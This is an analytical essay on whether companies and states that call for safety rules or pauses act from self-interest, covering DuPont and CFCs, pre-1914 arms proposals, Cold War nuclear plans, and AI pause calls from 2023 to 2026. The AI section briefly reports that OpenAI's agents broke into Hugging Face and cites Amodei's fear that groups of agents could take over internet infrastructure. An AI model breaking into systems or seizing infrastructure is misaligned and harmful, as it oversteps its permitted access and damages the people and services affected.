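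The critic Ralph Nader objected that the settlement let the companies off lightly. In *Smelly Business*, he recalled that the government had already decided against criminal charges. In 1971 a congressman released a secret Justice Department memorandum about the case. Care for Crash Victims lists the memorandum in *1970s polution control efforts*. But the memorandum gave the prosecutors' side, and the companies never had to answer it at trial.

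Fifteen states also tried to sue the carmakers directly in the Supreme Court (State of Washington, *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, 1970), but the Court sent them to the lower courts. According to a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs in the private lawsuits that followed the government's conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay and that the companies had not conspired to stop outside manufacturers from developing devices. As a result, nobody established in court how much sooner Americans would have had cleaner cars if the companies had competed, but the concessions concerned the private suits and don't show that the government was wrong.

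The decree became controversial, and by 1981 the Justice Department and the companies had agreed to let it lapse. A judge vacated the approval because they had not followed the required public procedure. A later version still required the companies to report cross-licences on emission controls. A decree meant to prevent collusion can also hinder useful joint research, and regulators had to judge which risk was greater.

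### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a rule must be bad if a company supports it out of self-interest. The company was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), with about a quarter of the market. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer.

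DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised to stop producing them if reputable evidence showed that they were harming health by depleting the ozone layer, but it maintained that the evidence was not yet good enough. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while many other countries kept using them. Around 1980, when stricter regulation looked unlikely, DuPont largely stopped researching substitutes.

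In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont announced it would support an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze consumption and then halve it by the end of the century.

A limit on CFCs could be profitable for DuPont in two ways. CFCs were an old, cheap product that many companies could make, but substitutes would be harder to produce and several times more expensive, so a company with DuPont's research staff could expect a good share of the market for them. A limit could also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. If output halved and the price tripled, revenue would rise by half, and refrigerator makers might well pay the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. The US Congress anticipated this and taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to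 recover the windfall.

Some Europeans suspected a commercial plan at the time. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that European officials and companies thought the Americans might have CFC substitutes ready. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's central argument in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) is that DuPont treated regulation as a business opportunity.

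DuPont's conduct only partly fits that interpretation. It had shelved its research on substitutes for several years, and in 1986 it said they would take about five more years if regulation made them worth developing. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel of scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the populated northern latitudes. Nine days later DuPont said it would phase out CFCs altogether. A company with a finished substitute and a plan to impose it on competitors would have had little reason to refuse the senators' request.

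The new evidence doesn't prove that DuPont acted from conscience. By 1988 it also faced possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and it had its own 1975 promise to consider. An international limit was better for DuPont than another purely American one, which would have left foreign competitors free to expand. Most likely, the science made regulation hard to avoid, and DuPont then preferred a form that suited its business. That would explain why it wanted a worldwide rule and time to develop substitutes, and why it moved faster when the evidence worsened.

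The limit on CFCs was right, whatever the mixture of motives behind it. Measurements in the Antarctic stratosphere in 1987 tied the ozone loss to chlorine from CFCs, and governments later strengthened the treaty to phase the chemicals out instead of only cutting their use. In January 2023 a United Nations-backed panel projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066. Rejecting the treaty because DuPont might profit from it would have been a serious mistake for any government.

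### Who used the tactic, and how often

None of the five cases clearly shows a trailing developer asking the leader to stop. Edison comes closest, but although he was losing ground, he was still in a strong position, with more stations than Westinghouse. M&M, Allied and DuPont were the largest producers in their markets, and the carmakers acted as an industry. This may be partly because established companies have the means to influence rules and standards. M&M had a vice president on the relevant subcommittee, and Allied could pay for 155 people to attend a meeting. Hydrolevel, M&M's lesser-known competitor, eventually resorted to a lawsuit.

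The dangers were real in all five cases, but the companies did not always seek a remedy that fitted them.

| Danger | A remedy that fitted it | What the companies sought or did |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage street wires | Bury and insulate all of them | Limit the voltage of alternating current |
| Boilers running dry | Place the probe high enough to allow for its delay | Tell customers that the delay broke the code |
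| Toxic fumes from plastic conduit | Restrict its use in tall buildings | Keep it out of the code entirely |
| Smog from car exhaust | Introduce working controls sooner | Allegedly agree not to compete on them |
| Loss of ozone | Limit CFCs worldwide | Oppose limits, then support one worldwide |

DuPont's eventual position is the only one in the last column that largely matches the remedy. Whether a position matched the remedy is easier to judge now than it was then. In 1980, for example, members of the fire association did not know they would later settle on a three-storey limit, and a cautious member could have voted in good faith to keep the plastic out until there was more research.

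The cases are also a poor guide to how often companies abuse safety rules. A dispute reaches the Supreme Court when somebody has suffered a loss, found evidence and paid for years of litigation, so the cases leave out standards that worked. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission counted 32,000 private standards from more than 420 organisations in the 1980s. The dissenting judges in the boiler case noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about its boiler code alone, and that the lawsuit concerned one dishonest answer. Even the majority had no doubt that most ASME officials served without concern for their employers' interests.

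There must also be abuses that nobody discovered. ASME's own investigation missed M&M's planted question, which came to light through a Senate hearing four years after the letter. The known cases show several ways a company can misuse a safety rule, but companies could misuse a much smaller or larger share of safety rules than a reader of court reports would guess.

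## Weaker states that proposed arms limits

Diplomatic history has clearer examples of a weaker competitor asking a stronger one to stop. The evidence of motive is also better, because ministers wrote to each other about what they hoped to gain and their governments eventually made those records public. Seeking an advantage is normal in arms talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three purposes, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that governments have usually pursued several at once.

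### Russia and the guns it could hardly afford

On 24 August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Muraviev, gave the diplomats in St Petersburg a message from Tsar Nicholas II. It invited their governments to a conference on "possible reduction in the excessive armaments which weigh upon all nations", according to the historian Carlton Hayes, whom the economics website Econlib quotes. Russia then proposed a programme, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, under which the powers would not enlarge their forces or military budgets for a fixed period. They would also introduce no new firearms "of whatever kind" and no stronger powders.

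Russia had a pressing reason to want arms limits. Engineers had found a way to make a field gun absorb its own recoil, so the crew didn't have to re-aim after every shot, and every army would soon need such guns. According to Stevenson's *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914* (2018), France's parliament set aside 226 million francs for its version. Germany spent 140 million marks on a gun without the new mechanism and soon had to start again.

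The Wairarapa Age article *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907) reported a St Petersburg correspondent's account of how the call for the conference began. At Easter 1898, when Russia and Austria both faced the cost of new artillery, Muraviev showed the finance minister, Sergei Witte, a paper by the war minister, General Kuropatkin. Kuropatkin wanted Russia and Austria to agree not to buy the new guns for ten years. Witte later wrote that he had objected because the offer would advertise Russia's poverty, and had suggested an appeal to all the powers instead.

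The tsar may have had other reasons. He knew the work of Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who argued that a modern war would ruin every country that fought it. According to the history blog 239 Days, the tsar may have been sincere, but many delegates soon suspected that his government had called the conference because it couldn't keep up.

The ban on new firearms would have affected the powers unequally. France had secretly put its new gun into mass production in 1897–98. The prototypes had fired up to 22 rounds a minute, while the new German gun fired between five and nine. A ban in 1899 could have left France, Russia's ally, with the better gun and Germany unable to replace the worse one. Russia was probably thinking only of its own budget, and the Germans did not yet know how the French gun worked. France made the gun public on 14 July 1899, while the delegates were still meeting at The Hague.

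At the conference, Russia reduced its main request to a five-year freeze on military budgets and on the size of peacetime armies, excluding colonial troops. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that Germans were not collapsing under the cost of their army. He also objected, fairly, that a country could obey the freeze and still become stronger, for example by building railways.

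The delegates resolved only that limits on military spending were desirable, though they did create a permanent court of arbitration and ban expanding bullets. Russia adopted a quick-firing gun in 1900 and Austria followed later in the decade, so both bore the expense that Kuropatkin had hoped to avoid. The agreement he originally proposed with Austria might have suited both countries equally well, but it would not have limited the German artillery that Russia would still have had to face.

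### A holiday proposed by the leader

In March 1912 Britain had 16 dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of battleship, and Germany had nine, according to *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Britain was also building faster. Yet Hansard records that on 18 March Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, offered to cancel Britain's new large warships for 1913 if Germany took a "holiday" from building that year. He expected Germany to start three and Britain to start five in response.

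Churchill repeated the idea in March 1913 and insisted it was "no appeal of weakness, panting or lagging behind". In the same speech, recorded in Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he compared the naval powers to manufacturers who replace their machinery every year without raising their output or profits. That October, in Manchester, he offered to delay four British ships for a year if Germany delayed two. The Spectator (1913) reported that the offer assumed the other great powers would join in. The offer also excluded some ships intended for Canada's contribution and anything Britain might need in the Mediterranean.

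Churchill told Parliament that a building holiday would not alter the navies' relative strength, which was only roughly true. Britain would have given up five ships and Germany three, or Britain four and Germany two, and either exchange would have reduced Britain's numerical lead by two. Churchill had said in 1912 that the strength of navies at war should be compared by subtraction, not by percentages. But Britain also had many more of the older battleships, which lost fighting value with every new ship Germany built, and a holiday would have slowed that loss. The exceptions for Canada and the Mediterranean also favoured Britain, because they would have let it keep adding ships while Germany waited.

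Churchill's private letters, quoted by the naval historian Maurer (2014), are also mixed evidence of his motives. In August 1912 he told a newspaper editor that if Britain kept up its effort, it would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". In May 1914 he admitted to the prime minister and the foreign secretary that he did not expect an agreement. He asked to raise the subject with the Germans anyway because he was having trouble over naval spending, which many in his own party wanted to cut. A German refusal would help him resist them. Yet he had also drawn up an agenda that included limits on the size of ships and mutual inspections, and he wanted to take it to Germany in person. He would hardly have needed so much detail if he had wanted only a refusal.

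Many Germans thought the offer was a trick. In the view of the conservative newspaper *Kreuz-Zeitung*, Churchill was asking for a pause because Britain could no longer keep up, although Britain had launched 29 large warships to Germany's 17 between 1908 and 1912. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more polite in April 1913. According to a press cable headed *Britain and Germany*, he called the mere possibility of such a proposal a great step forward and said he was waiting for concrete terms. Privately, his government asked Britain to stop mentioning the idea. The navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that it would encourage German politicians who wanted to spend less on ships, and in February 1914 he said that Germany would reject even a formal offer.

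Britain and Germany had not agreed to a holiday when they went to war in August 1914. Maurer argues that Germany would have done better to work with Churchill, though that is easier to judge in hindsight. Still, Germany trailed a richer rival that had promised to build two ships for every extra German one, so it had little to gain by racing on. It could have asked Britain to count the Canadian ships and to sign the political agreement that Germany wanted. A holiday was also practical, since the main naval powers agreed to a ten-year one in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

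### Clauses meant for refusal

Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Edward Goschen, noted in his diary that the Germans disliked the holiday partly because they couldn't very well accept it and Britain might later blame them for refusing. *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), a study of American and Soviet negotiations by the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee, uses the word "joker" for a deliberate form of this tactic, in which a government adds a clause to an otherwise attractive plan because it knows the other side cannot accept it. When the other side rejects the plan, the proposer can accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. The American demand for inspections in the 1970 warhead talks was a joker if Kieninger is right about it.

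The first American and Soviet plans for controlling the atomic bomb each contained at least one clause that fits the description. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet one five days later.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of all dangerous atomic work | Every country bans atomic weapons |
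| American bombs | The United States keeps them until the controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | The authority's inspectors have free access | No inspectors at first; each country punishes its own offenders |
| Veto over punishments | The great powers give it up | The great powers keep it |

The United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In August 1945, Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build one, and spies in the American project helped it. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs within months, with nobody checking whether the Soviet laboratories had stopped work. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs. If that agreement had then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have lost time and revealed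 to the Americans where its facilities were.

Both sides also had honest reasons for the order they wanted. President Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. A Soviet leader could reasonably refuse to stop work at the request of the United States, which was itself testing bombs at Bikini Atoll that month.

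Stalin used disarmament mainly as a propaganda tool, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. His secret bomb programme is weak evidence for this, because a government that sincerely feared the bomb would also have kept working on one until its rival agreed to stop. Gromyko's plan is stronger evidence because it included no inspectors, so the programme could have continued after the ban.

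The loss of the veto was the most likely joker in Baruch's plan, a condition the Soviet Union could not be expected to accept. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier version, thought the clause would add nothing to the world's safety and would make a Soviet refusal almost certain. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to confront it, whatever the voting rules. Baruch kept the clause. In December 1946 the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which Western governments considered too weak, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb. The plan would have been harder to refuse without the veto clause, but Stalin wanted a bomb and would probably have refused anyway.

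A government that makes an offer it expects the other side to refuse risks having it accepted. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel the intermediate-range missiles it planned to put in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Mikhail Gorbachev's plan of January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 had a similar origin, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The plan's drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and they expected to gain publicity and a stronger negotiating position. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, reportedly reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. Gorbachev hoped the plan would revive the talks, and because it came from his own generals, adopting it also made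 it hard for them to oppose deep cuts.

Several American officials dismissed the 1986 plan as propaganda, but President Reagan wanted to discuss it and wrote in his diary, "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them." His government ignored most of the plan but took up the part on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union then accepted the American offer of 1981, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class of missiles. One of the most successful arms agreements of the Cold War had begun as a proposal whose drafters expected the other side to refuse it. The treaty also broke new ground in verification, as the National Security Archive (2019) noted on the day the treaty expired.

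### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev said the halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The idea came from an American research group, the Center for Defense Information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the group took it to Moscow after the Reagan administration turned it down.

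Which country was behind depends on the measure. The Soviet Union had more warheads, but the United States was ahead in much of the technology and wanted to test new designs. A joint halt would have been a bigger setback for whichever side had more designs waiting to be tested.

American officials had some grounds for calling the halt tactical. They suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and didn't need another soon, according to *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), an interview with an American physicist who advised on the project to monitor the halt. In March 1986, *Soviet Reported Acting to Begin New Atom Tests* (Gordon, 1986) reported that satellite photographs showed the Soviets digging holes and tunnels for new tests. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* called the halt a propaganda campaign that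 had not interfered with Soviet military programmes. When Gorbachev extended the halt again that August, FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he was speaking mainly to Reagan's critics in the West.

But FBIS also noticed that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public, and suggested that he might be under pressure to resume testing. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) listed the halt among the policies that some Soviet military and industrial officials thought harmed their interests. A secret memorandum to the party leadership, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), supports both the charge that the halt was propaganda and the evidence that it was a sacrifice. Its five signatories wrote that the halt had been of "great importance in political terms"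 and advised announcing its end late in the week, when Western media gave the fullest coverage. They also warned that the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime and that waiting longer could harm Soviet security.

The halt was therefore good publicity, but it was also evidence of sincerity, because it required a sacrifice that a purely tactical proposer would usually avoid. Gorbachev may have felt more strongly than those who wrote the memorandum. The historian Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, writes of an "inner moral repugnance" towards nuclear weapons.

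Reagan's officials also doubted that anyone could verify a test ban. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, and Time reported that Reagan, who had refused to discuss a ban, then suggested a meeting of experts. In July 1986 American seismologists recruited for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, began installing instruments in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987), by the American physicist who negotiated the agreement, reports that they and their Soviet colleagues had three stations about 200 kilometres from the site by the end of August. Hardliners in the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, objected to letting foreigners in. When Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, his adviser Evgeny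 Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

After the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, officials sealed the instruments before each Soviet test, so the stations were useful for checking a halt but not for measuring the tests that followed it. The Reagan administration obstructed the matching stations in Nevada. It limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of monitoring in order to keep testing. Paine and Cochran both worked for a ban, so neither was neutral. But a State Department spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, said that a halt was not in America's security interests, an objection that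 better monitoring could not have removed.

Congress was more receptive, and in August 1986 the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate agreed six years later, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The 1992 law allowed up to 15 more tests by September 1996 to check repairs to unsafe or unreliable warheads, and after that it banned American tests only if other countries had stopped. Those terms answered some of the objections to Gorbachev's original offer. The Soviet Union had dissolved before the law passed, so the seismologists' work can explain only part of the change. The law also required negotiations for a worldwide ban, which produced a treaty in 1996. The treaty isn't in force, but von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed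 country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

### From governments to companies

A company can likewise keep the useful part of a rival's proposal and change the rest. In the earlier example of an unequal race with a shared harm of 1, A would refuse B's pause because it let B draw level. If A instead offered a pause that removed the same danger but preserved A's four-in-five chance of coming first, A would get 8.4, up from 7.4 in a race, and B would get 3.6, up from 2.6. That is less than the 6 B had hoped for, but B would still have a reason to accept. A and B would also have to agree on which terms preserve A's chance, which is harder than calculating what the pause is worth.

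The order of the steps matters to companies for the same reason it did in 1946. If the leading company has to stop before inspectors can enter the trailing company's data centres, the trailing company could use the interval to catch up. If the trailing company has to reveal its methods before the leader stops, the leader could learn from them and then withdraw. People within a company can also support a pause for different reasons, as Akhromeyev and Gorbachev did with the same abolition plan. A laboratory's safety researchers and its sales director, for example, could have different motives.

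Companies have less freedom to negotiate with each other than governments do. Britain and Germany could have agreed on a naval holiday through their ambassadors, so the Germans had some reason to complain when Churchill made his offers in public speeches. Antitrust law makes it safer for companies to appeal publicly to a government than to agree privately with competitors, so a public appeal is weaker evidence of a stunt when it comes from a company.

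When the Soviet Union stopped testing, it gave up military information but had no customers to lose. An AI developer that stopped alone for 19 months could lose much of its business, and its investors might not let it try. A developer that only calls for a pause, however, gives up almost nothing and might attract customers and staff who want a responsible company. Companies do have one advantage over states, because a government can force all of them to admit inspectors, which no one could do to the Soviet Union under Stalin.

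Evidence of governments' motives took a long time to appear. Churchill's letter of May 1914 to the prime minister and foreign secretary was published in a collection of his papers in 1969, after all three men had died. The Soviet memorandum of 1986 was secret when Congress was first debating a test halt. Companies may never open their files, but a lawsuit can expose them. This happened within a decade to the boiler-parts manufacturer that boasted of its influence over the safety code.

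## Calls for restraint in AI from 2023 to 2026

The best-known case of this kind in AI involves Elon Musk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, and in the same month he set up a company to compete with OpenAI. A lawsuit has since exposed some of the evidence, and OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about these events under oath three years later.

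### Musk, the pause letter and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and independent experts would use it to write shared safety rules. The signatories gave no test score or amount of computing power to define "more powerful", so a laboratory would have had to decide for itself whether a system near the limit exceeded it.

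Only OpenAI had publicly reached that limit. Every other developer could have kept training up to GPT-4's level, as B does in the earlier example where the threshold is set at A's position. Musk's own moves that year came in this order.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI, usually written xAI, in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter |
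| 29 March | The press reports that Musk has signed |
| Mid-April | The press reports the incorporation and a large purchase of chips |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| November | xAI releases its first model, Grok |

The incorporation date comes from a state filing. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported the date and that Musk had been hiring engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. Silicon Republic put the purchase at 10,000 graphics processors, citing Business Insider, whose source saw little reason besides the AI project for Twitter to spend so much. Neither report gives an exact date for the purchase, so Musk may have ordered the chips before or after he signed.

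In its counterclaims in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) alleged that a moratorium would have stalled it "while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". It also alleged that Musk used the months before July to recruit researchers with the promise of building a rival, and that his lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents without mentioning the new company. These allegations come from a competitor that Musk was suing. The company was also secret for less time than the allegations suggest, because the Wall Street Journal found its state filing within about five weeks.

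The dates support the accusation against Musk better than the terms of the pause do. A six-month pause would have ended in late September, before xAI had released anything, and Grok was still weaker than GPT-4 when it came out. The pause would have narrowed Musk's gap with OpenAI by delaying OpenAI up to six months, but he couldn't have closed it in that time. A longer pause would have helped him more, and six months was only the minimum. Google and Anthropic already had large language models and could have used the time much better, but their chief executives didn't sign.

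Most of the signatories had no laboratory to protect. Among the first 1,100 or so, Fortune (2023) named Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and two people who ran AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, best known for generating images, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder listed the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, as well as three employees of DeepMind, Google's AI company. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. In Yandle's terms, one signatory may have been a bootlegger, but his reasons for signing wouldn't explain those of the many Baptists who also signed.

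Musk had warned publicly about AI for years before the letter. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and in 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research. In April 2023, with the launch of X.AI already in the news, he told Tucker Carlson that AI had the potential for "civilization destruction", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Despite his warnings, he had helped to found OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to DeepMind, so he had already responded to one developer he distrusted by starting a competitor.

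### What the 2026 trial revealed

Musk accused OpenAI's founders of betraying its charitable purpose, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him why he hadn't disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. In that live account, Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the state filing dates the incorporation before his signature.

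His answer explains why he felt no duty to disclose, but not why he signed. It also makes his signature sound minor, which is awkward because he was signing a warning about an "out-of-control race".

Some of the other evidence concerned competition, but not the letter. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes a 2016 email in which Musk worried that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" with DeepMind and that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake. The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI* reported that he conceded on the witness stand that xAI probably wouldn't be the first to build artificial general intelligence. Musk clearly saw AI as a race in which he was behind. But most people in the industry also saw it as a race, and neither statement shows what he hoped a pause would do for him.

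Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Musk's lawyer during an argument over testimony about AI's dangers that it was "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite those risks. She excluded the testimony because the trial was not about AI safety.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged after two weeks of trial. On 18 May the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors never reached the merits. The merits concerned what OpenAI's founders did with Musk's donations, not why he signed a letter five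 years after he left.

The timing and the silence about X.AI are documented, but the claim that Musk signed to slow OpenAI down is an inference from them. No court has ruled on that claim.

### Three calls from inside the industry

Musk continued developing AI without waiting for a pause. According to OpenAI, xAI went on to build a supercomputer with 100,000 processors in three months, ten times the number reported in 2023, and planned to expand it tenfold. The calls for restraint in 2026 came from people at the most advanced companies, who had much more AI development to slow down than Musk had in 2023.

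On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. It reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and warned that AI might come to design its own successors with little human involvement. The headline of Pigman's article, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, is stronger than the words the article quotes. Anthropic argued that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Anthropic wanted major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that all of them could check. In the meantime, it offered to bring officials, scientists and competitors together to work out how such a system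 could operate.

Critics noticed that this committed Anthropic to little. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic's willingness to take part as vague. The offer would take effect only if China, the United States and every important competitor agreed, and as of June none of them had. As with Churchill's naval holiday, this raised the suspicion that the proposer expected a refusal. But Anthropic maintained that stopping alone would achieve much less, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can reasonably insist that the others stop too.

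The employees' letter followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, but they wanted to be able to pause development later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause".

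Some of these employees were senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios, so the OpenAI staff who signed were hardly defying management. Zhao's signature is the clearest support from anyone at Meta, though a personal signature doesn't bind a company. Nolan names nobody from the French developer Mistral or from a Chinese company.

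Amodei went further than the letter in an essay of 12 September, calling for an immediate slowdown. Amodei's reasons were that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, as AI played a growing part in building its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a determined group of agents would do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable but no better aligned agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would begin with outside evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did.

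Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman promised similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. In November, Amodei followed the essay with proposals for legislation.

The US and Chinese governments, whose help the plan needed, were less keen. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and thought that AI companies could regulate themselves. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering.

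### Who was ahead

Musk was clearly trailing in 2023, since he had no model. The ranking of developers in 2026 changed from month to month and depended on the measure used.

Epoch AI's May scores were too close to rank the leading American companies, but they covered only released models. In April, Anthropic had revealed that it was holding back a system called Mythos, which had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This report's definition of a leader counts unreleased systems, and by that definition Anthropic was probably ahead when it made its June offer. But OpenAI also had an unreleased research model, and outsiders could not compare it with Mythos.

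Musk conceded on 9 July that Anthropic was ahead, after it had released Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable," he said (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). He expected Anthropic to have a second Mythos ready soon. Praise from a competitor is better evidence than a company's own claims, although Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, also did business with Anthropic.

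By the time Amodei published his essay, it was less clear who was ahead. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race, but he was judging largely by its business, which had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, 169, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Amodei was therefore speaking for either the leader or a very close second, while Musk, who endorsed him, was further behind.

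Each man's statements can be set against his company's position at the time.

| | Position | View of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2023 | No model yet | Signed the pause letter |
| Musk, September 2026 | Trailing | "Dario is right" |
| Amodei, on the 2023 letter | Trailing in 2023 | Thinks the pause "made little sense" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Leader or close second | Called for a slowdown |
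| Altman, spring 2026 | About level with Anthropic | Accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" |
| Altman, July 2026 | Behind Anthropic, by Musk's account | Wanted to pace development |
| Altman, September 2026 | Ahead on Epoch AI's index | Backed Amodei |

A critic could attribute Musk's two statements to a wish to catch up and Amodei's to a wish to stay ahead. Altman's position is harder to explain by competitive motives. He came to support pacing when OpenAI seemed to be behind, which looks tactical, but the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month. He still supported a slowdown in September, when OpenAI had just released the model with the best score.

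Amodei gives his own explanation for the change. He writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them during a pause, like psychologists experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, show plenty of the behaviour researchers need to study. He wrote this in 2026, which makes it weaker evidence of what he thought in 2023. Still, Anthropic was one of the companies that the GPT-4 threshold would have favoured, and he didn't support the pause.

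### What the companies did next

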